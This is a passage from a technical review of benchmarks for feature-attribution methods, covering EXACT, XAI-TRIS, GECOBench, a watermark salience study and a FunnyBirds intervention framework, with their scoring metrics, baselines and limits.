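*EXACT* uses three scores, all of which are 1 for a perfect explanation:

- Top-k precision: if there are k correct pixels, the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that are correct. It is unrelated to the precision of a feature.
- Earth mover's score: 1 minus the average distance that importance must travel to cover the correct pixels evenly, divided by the largest distance in the image.
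- Mass accuracy: the share of all importance that falls on correct pixels.

Suppose an image is a row of four pixels and the first two are correct. If we break ties at random, the scores are:

| Explanation | Top-k precision | Earth mover's score | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

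The last explanation contains no information but gets 0.67 on the earth mover's score, so such a score means little without a baseline. The second explanation would be right for a classifier that uses only the first pixel, and only mass accuracy gives it a perfect score. But mass accuracy would also give it a perfect score if the classifier used both pixels, so it cannot detect when an explanation omits a pixel the classifier uses.

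### Edge detectors as a baseline

*XAI-TRIS* compares explanation methods with random scores and with edge detectors, which don't use the classifier. One edge detector, the Laplace filter, measures how much a pixel differs from its neighbours. It beat nearly all the explanation methods for moved shapes and for XOR, both on smoothed noise. *EXACT* also reports that popular methods often struggle to beat random scores, and that explanations vary between types of network that are equally accurate.

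The filter probably does well because smoothed noise changes gradually, while the shapes have clearer outlines. An explanation method that also responds to outlines can therefore score well without reflecting anything the classifier has learned. Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on the same planted shapes.

EXACT also includes a benchmark with more realistic backgrounds, made from the brain scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37. Each image has three to five artificial lesions, either all round or all irregular, and the classifier must tell which. The correct explanation is every pixel of every lesion. A classifier may need far fewer pixels, since one lesion is enough to identify the type of all the others and the types differ in their outlines. Explanations improved with deeper pretraining and with pretraining on the same collection of scans.

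### Gendered words

In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted features in text. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The classifier has to identify the version, so this problem has three classes. Since the other words are the same in every version, Wilming and colleagues argue that the altered words are the only possible correct explanation. In a second dataset, they altered only the words that refer to the subject of the sentence, so "Aunt" stays the same.

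They tested eight methods on BERT, a pretrained language model, after retraining different parts of it. With all gendered words altered, the retrained models were at least 98.7% accurate. Integrated gradients had the highest mass accuracy for every version of BERT, and LIME and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, also did well. None of the eight methods matched a baseline that scores each word by its covariance with the label, without using the classifier. A benchmark whose answers come from the labels favours such a baseline, so a method can score below it and still describe the classifier correctly.

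Mass accuracy was mostly below 0.25 on the second dataset and often higher on the first. Wilming and colleagues attribute the difference to the second dataset having fewer informative words, which also made the classifiers less accurate. Part of the difference must come from the score itself, because spreading importance evenly over the seven-word example sentence would give 0.43 in the first dataset, where three words are correct, and 0.29 in the second, where two are.

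The second dataset has a problem like the one with control flow features. If a sentence contains both "she" and "him", the classifier needs other words to determine which of them is the subject. The benchmark counts importance assigned to those other words as an error.

### Salience or information

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output backwards through its layers to the pixels. In a famous example, LRP was applied to a classifier of horse pictures and highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. Many people took this as proof that LRP reveals what a network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) test in *Feature salience* whether LRP might have highlighted the watermark simply because it is conspicuous.

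They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three training sets:

- confounded: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent watermark;
- balanced: half the images in each class have it;
- no watermark: none of the images have it.

The networks trained on confounded images relied on the watermark. Their AUROC (the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture) was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. The networks trained on balanced images scored 0.89 on both.

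Clark and colleagues then took test images with and without the watermark and divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it for all three kinds of network, although it should be much higher for the confounded networks if attributions showed what a network had learned. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explains, for the confounded and balanced networks only. Deconvolution is another method that passes signals backwards through the network, and LRP-ε and LRP-αβ are versions of LRP.

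| Method | Watermark present or absent | Confounded or balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP-αβ | 67% | 3% |
| Laplace filter | 39% | 0% |

The last column slightly understates the effect of training because it appears to give that effect as a share of all the variation, including the large part due to the watermark. As a share of the variation the watermark doesn't explain, the effect would be roughly 5% to 10%, which is still small for networks that respond so differently to the watermark.

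Clark and colleagues also inverted the colour code so that 0 meant bright and 1 meant dark, which leaves the pictures looking the same, and retrained the networks. Adding the watermark then lowered the ratio for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε but still raised it for deconvolution and LRP-αβ. This is partly because a method that multiplies weights by pixel values, as integrated gradients does for a linear score, gives a brighter pixel more importance under the usual code and less under the inverted one.

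Another experiment changed the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images, whether or not lightness had been informative during training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that these attributions mostly reflect conspicuous structure in the image and are largely independent of the network. The experiments strongly support the narrower claim that a highlighted watermark is not evidence of a learned shortcut, but they don't show that the watermark had no influence on f. The attributions gave watermarks the most importance in networks trained without them, and the AUROC of these networks fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 on balanced ones, where watermarks appeared. An unfamiliar object can disturb a classifier that has never learned to associate it with a class. The study also leaves out LIME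 and the plain gradient.

### Measuring what the classifier uses

The September 2026 framework by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scores each part of an input by how much the output of f changes without it. It starts from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. Some training images lack parts, so the classifier has already seen inputs like those produced by removing one. Classifier accuracy matters less here than in the other benchmarks, because the effect of removing a part can be measured even when the classifier is inaccurate.

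Miró-Nicolau and colleagues apply the framework to three kinds of data. The first is black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, in 47 classes. For time series, they go around the outline of each silhouette and record the distance from its centre to each point. The third dataset is a table with three columns, each a multiple of 0.01 between 0 and 1. Its label is positive if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

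An intervention on the table lowers one column by 0.01.

The similarity between true and estimated importance is the sum, over all coordinates, of the smaller of the two values. Both sets of scores are scaled to sum to 1, so a perfect match has similarity 1. The table gives averages, with a dash where a method was not tested. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity with its activity at a baseline input. RISE hides random parts of the input, T-SHAP is a version of SHAP for time series, and LORE derives rules from artificial inputs near x.

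| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | – | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | – | 0.64 |
| SHAP (sampling version) | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | – |
| T-SHAP (sliding windows) | – | 0.42 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.78 |

No method did well on all three. The gradient's near-perfect result on the table is almost inevitable, because a step of 0.01 changes f by approximately 0.01 times the gradient. Integrated gradients and SHAP measure the difference from a distant baseline, so they score lower on this test because it measures the effect of a small step. A larger step could produce a different ranking.

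The ranking of methods on silhouettes depends on the score used. LIME had the lowest similarity but was the best at separating important from unimportant pixels, with a score of 0.93. The gradient scored 0.50, about what a random map would get. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and SHAP first divided the image into segments, which separated the bird from the background. Segmentation helps a method find the bird but not the part of the bird that the classifier uses.

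### When the classifier ignores the planted feature

In a benchmark based on the labels, researchers know which pixels they planted but not which pixels the classifier uses. If the classifier ignores half of the planted feature, a perfect explanation of the classifier will leave out that half and may score lower as a result. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for defining the correct answer independently of the model. *EXACT* also acknowledges that a model may use only some of the planted pixels and that, in practice, models use suppressors too.

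A classifier can't do better than chance without using at least part of the planted feature, so high accuracy is some reassurance, but the classifier may not use the whole feature. Suppose a classifier in the LIN scenario with white noise checks only whether there is a T in the top-left corner, and is right 95% of the time. The L is the same size, so using both corners would multiply the signal-to-noise ratio by √2 and raise the accuracy to 99%. If one corner already gave 99%, both would give 99.95%, a difference that is hard to detect with a normal test set.

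With smoothed noise, the best possible classifier must use suppressors. More accurate classifiers therefore rely more on pixels that the benchmark counts as wrong.

GECOBench is designed to avoid the objection by making the altered words the only informative ones. These words are still redundant, because "She", "her" and "Aunt" all reveal the same label. A pretrained model may also respond to other words. BERT may associate "kitchen" with women, even though the word is equally common in all three classes. Wilming and colleagues found that retraining BERT's embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, improved the explanations while accuracy barely changed, and they attribute this to a reduction in gender bias. If they are right, at least some of the importance that the methods had assigned to other words was correct, because the biased classifier was using those words.

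Intervening on the input answers the objection directly, but removing one part at a time fails when parts are redundant. In the three-bit example, removing one bit at a time gave every bit of (0, 0, 1) a score of zero, although f depends on the first two. Removing parts in combination would reveal the dependence, but researchers would need a rule for dividing the credit among the parts, such as the Shapley value.

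The watermark study instead compares networks that demonstrably learned different things and checks whether their explanations differ, so it doesn't require a known correct explanation for any single image. The drop in AUROC shows that the networks learned the shortcut, so the result can't be due to a failure to learn it. This design only tests whether a method detects the difference, so passing it would not show that the rest of the explanation is right.

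The objection is easy to check for a linear classifier, because its weights are visible. If the weights outside the shapes are close to zero and a method still places importance there, the method is at fault. If they are large, the method may be reporting suppressors that the classifier uses.

### From artificial to real data

Results from one benchmark may not predict results on another, let alone on real data. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert (2024) finds that attribution methods' scores on one image dataset do not necessarily generalise to other datasets. In the September 2026 framework, the gradient's similarity fell from 0.98 on the table to 0.38 on silhouettes under the same definition of importance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard tests on artificial data as a complement to evaluations in real applications.

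Failures on simple benchmarks generalize better than successes. If a method highlights suppressors in a simple linear problem, it has no general guarantee against doing so elsewhere, and anyone who wants to rely on it for real scans needs a reason to think those scans are different. But a method may find a bright T on white noise only because the T is easy to see. Real applications can hide this weakness. Clark and colleagues point out that in Atari video games, which are also used to showcase attributions, the objects that matter contrast sharply with a plain background, so a method that merely follows contrast would look convincing.

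Planting features in real images makes the backgrounds more realistic, but not the features themselves. The artificial lesions are the only difference between the two classes of brain scans, because the researchers place them at random on scans of healthy people. A real disease may also change tissue outside the visible lesions, and a classifier could use those changes. An explanation that highlighted them would be correct for patients, but highlighting tissue outside the lesions lowers an explanation's score on the benchmark.
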